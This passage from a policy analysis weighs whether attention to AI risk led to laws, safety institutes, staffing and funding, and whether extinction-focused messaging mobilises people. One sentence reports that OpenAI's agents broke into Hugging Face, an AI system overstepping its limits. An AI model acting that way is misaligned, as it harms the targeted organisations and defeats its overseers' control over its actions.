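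Congress can keep funding a programme after its legal authority expires, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists preparedness among the areas that its 2027 bill supports. The federal government also still has a pandemic preparedness office, and a Senate committee approved a nominee to lead it, according to CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward*. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Vaccines of this type had been the quickest to develop against Covid.

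Shulman said in 2023 that Covid had not ended the neglect of the worst pandemics, and that therefore still looks right, at least for the United States. He meant diseases much deadlier than Covid, while these laws cover preparedness in general. But preparedness for the worst pandemics is unlikely to have gained much when general preparedness gained so little.

Other countries did somewhat more. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States announced it was leaving the organisation.

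*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, accepts that political will faded after Covid but expects AI to be different, because a virus retreats while people will depend on AI more each year. Growing dependence is a good reason to expect attention to AI to last, but a weaker reason to expect attention to the risk of catastrophe to last, because people can get used to a technology they use every day.

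Covid may also be too pessimistic a comparison. Arguments over masks and vaccines made public health partisan in the United States, so some of the attention to Covid probably made new laws harder to pass. Voters had not split over AI in this way by late 2025.

### Many bills and few laws about catastrophe

Legislators have proposed far more AI bills than they have passed. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* lists 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, almost none of which became law. States passed 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to the 2025 edition. In 2025 state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which counts differently, found that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 measures that year, or roughly one for every ten bills.

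Few of these laws deal with catastrophe. The best-known AI law that Congress passed in 2025, the Take It Down Act, makes websites remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. By July 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

The number of bills is a poor measure of what attention to AI risk has achieved, because a legislator can introduce a bill with little effort to show voters that they have noticed an issue. Wolfe's result also suggests that press coverage won't necessarily help the bill pass.

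A researcher could test whether attention caused the laws by checking whether states where local coverage of AI risk rose most were later more likely to pass laws on it. The main rival explanation is the spread of AI. As more people used chatbots and came across fake videos, legislators had reasons to act that didn't depend on the news. This probably explains many of the laws on deepfakes and chatbots, but not those on catastrophic risk, because no legislator's constituents had experienced an AI catastrophe.

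### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The table compares the main rules that deal with risks from the most capable models.

| Rule | Date | What developers must do or have promised | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable models | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In effect January 2026 | Publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, protect staff who raise concerns | Yes |
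| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Yes |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No |

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the most important requirement is an independent evaluation before a company releases a model, but none of the three state laws includes one. European lawmakers have delayed some of the AI Act's other duties, including those on high-risk uses, to December 2027 and August 2028.

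The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the attention of 2023 can't explain why the Act exists. It may explain the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which weren't in the original proposal and which negotiators settled on in December 2023. But ChatGPT's success would have given negotiators a reason to add those rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

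California's history suggests that preparation and compromise mattered more than attention. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing before release. It attracted national coverage and heavy lobbying, and the governor vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, whose report helped shape SB 53, a weaker bill without the testing requirement. SB 53 drew less public argument and became law in 2025. The fight over SB 1047 may still have helped by persuading the governor that he needed to sign something.

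New York and Illinois then had a workable text to borrow from in California's law, which partly explains their own laws. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the breaches can't have caused it.

They are a more plausible cause of the White House accord. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei called for slower development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), by the Associated Press, describes the commitments, which nobody can enforce in court. The year's largest burst of attention to AI risk had so far produced the weakest instrument in the table. Timing may be part of the reason, since a legislature can rarely write and pass a law in three months.

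It may also reflect lobbying. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that there are 3,570 registered federal AI lobbyists, and that in the UK, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1. A count of meetings doesn't show who changed a minister's mind, but a researcher could compare drafts of a bill from before and after the meetings to see which duties were removed.

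Industry lost one contest in 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. But that December the president signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made some federal funding depend on states dropping those laws. The number of state laws that remain in force will be a better measure of lasting support than the number passed.

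### The institutes and their budgets

Britain is the clearest case of public money following attention to AI risk. In April 2023 its government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute says it has a budget of about £66 million a year (roughly $85 million) and more than 100 technical staff.

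Even here, attention to catastrophe was not the only cause. The government had announced the taskforce in a security review published on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. At first it was also meant to build up British industry. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it, and the work turned to safety. Hogarth was an investor who had recently warned of a race towards "God-like AI". The attention of that spring probably affected the purpose of the money more than the decision to spend it. Records of how ministers described the taskforce before and after that spring would help to settle this.

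The United States created a similar institute in November 2023, and Congress provided up to $10 million for its first full year. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

Britain and the United States both saw intense coverage of AI risk in 2023, so coverage alone doesn't explain why one country's institute has more than eight times the budget of the other's. Political structure might explain the difference, because Britain has fewer institutions that can block a decision than the United States does. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues found that new social policies came with more resources where there were fewer such institutions, though the effect weakened when they allowed for longer delays in budgeting.

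Britain has also done roughly the opposite of empty responsiveness by funding an institute without passing the law that would give it powers. The government's promised AI bill has stalled, and the institute can test models only as far as companies cooperate. Illinois now requires audits, but how well they work will depend partly on whether the state pays staff to read them.

The institutes' money is large enough to affect estimates of neglectedness. Linch put spending on AI safety at about $300 million in 2022. Adding about $95 million a year for the two institutes raises R to $395 million. Under the logarithmic rule, this lowers the value of another dollar by about a quarter. Even if the attention in spring 2023 only redirected the British money, it still added to R, because funds for British industry would not have counted as safety spending.

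### People and private money

In early 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had more than 25 one-to-one conversations about work on catastrophic risks, mostly with senior managers and researchers. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), he reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some had moved from other work, as when the research group Rethink Priorities started an AI policy think tank. Others were newcomers who joined after AI safety became prominent.

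Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people were working full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, though the earlier count may have missed more organisations. The increase arguably meets Shulman's test of more than a few hundred people, but only if attention brought most of them.

Todd was summarising the impressions of insiders he couldn't name, though they were in a good position to know why people had joined. Training programmes could provide better evidence by asking applicants what had first interested them and comparing the number of applications with the trend before 2023. The field was already growing, and earlier grants had paid for many of the courses and fellowships that new people joined. Improvements in AI could also have drawn researchers who had never read a story about extinction.

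Some people working on AI risk moved from other causes, and donors and researchers who switch to AI can leave other risks more neglected. Todd guessed that at least 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risks were going to AI or to problems connected with it. He noted that nuclear security received perhaps $30 million a year from all philanthropists and almost nothing from the movement, but he did not say that money had moved from nuclear security to AI.

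Private funding didn't keep up with the number of people. Todd reported that donors had less to give than before while the number of projects worth funding had grown dramatically, so an extra dollar seemed to do more good. The fall in funding could explain this by itself, so Todd's report doesn't establish the multiplier view, in which attention makes each grant more useful by supplying people. FTX's donors had provided about $100 million of the roughly $215 million in Larsen's list for 2022. Removing that sum alone would nearly double the value of another dollar under the logarithmic rule.

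Todd also thought that mentors and managers were again the main shortage, since many of the new people were junior. Attention can bring in a hundred graduates within a few months, but training someone to supervise them takes years.

Groups that organise the public remain small. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimate in *AI in on the march* that civic work on AI safety receives less than 0.1% of global AI funding. The comparison is a little unfair, since most AI funding pays for chips and data centres, but it shows how much less money campaigners have than the companies they want to regulate.

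### Do warnings of extinction mobilise people?

Some campaigners think that attention has achieved so little because the message is wrong. Staff of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, and the campaign agency Blue State made this case together. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation and probably won't. They give three psychological reasons:

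- People avoid reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress in AI feel unrealistic to them.
- They engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

They also point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

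In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

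The method forces people to choose, but it measures only how messages compare, so the lowest-ranked theme could still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One odd message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a poorly chosen message could have done the same to another theme.

The test also didn't measure whether anyone acted. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This weakens the case that focusing on jobs gets people to act.

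*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial that came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The order differs from the American one, where jobs came first, but extinction ranked last in both.

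The post also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is much easier than joining a march, so the numbers don't show how much more people care about data centres. A planned data centre also gives people a single decision to oppose, and campaigners against extinction have no equally local target.

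Supporters of this argument disagree about whether extinction warnings have lowered concern. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, say it has held steady at around 60%, citing Seismic's research among other polls. Different poll questions may explain the gap, but the fall has not been established.

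Other evidence suggests that warnings can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. In a small pilot by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and both studies measured opinions straight afterwards. They show that people can take extinction seriously when someone explains it, but not that they will do anything about it later.

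The most direct reply comes from ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on the risk of extinction from AI. Experts had told the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and that it should stick to current issues, according to *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers, along with more than 90 US congressional offices, and credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada's parliament.

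*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's recruitment of British lawmakers with eight other campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concludes that further funding for the group is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. It also mentions a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. Debates, hearings and a proposed amendment are real results, but they have not yet produced a law.

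The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. Extinction may be a poor subject for a petition but a good one for a private meeting, where a member of parliament has half an hour to question an expert. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* still calls ControlAI's work critical. The two sides continue to disagree about whether lawmakers will act on what they have heard without pressure from voters.

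Trippenbach and colleagues think they won't, and want to use concern about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce larger risks. The forum post's best example is the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. The campaign that followed helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the kind of material she saw. Incident reporting and independent audits for AI could similarly protect both children and everyone else.

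A moving case can get too much credit for a law. A 2025 Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence links bans on facial recognition in cities like San Francisco to anger at the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020, so his arrest could not have led to it.

California's 2025 session also counts somewhat against the idea that a concrete harm leads to broader rules. Legislators responded to worries about children and chatbots with SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. They addressed catastrophic risks in a separate bill, SB 53, which passed without a mass movement behind it.
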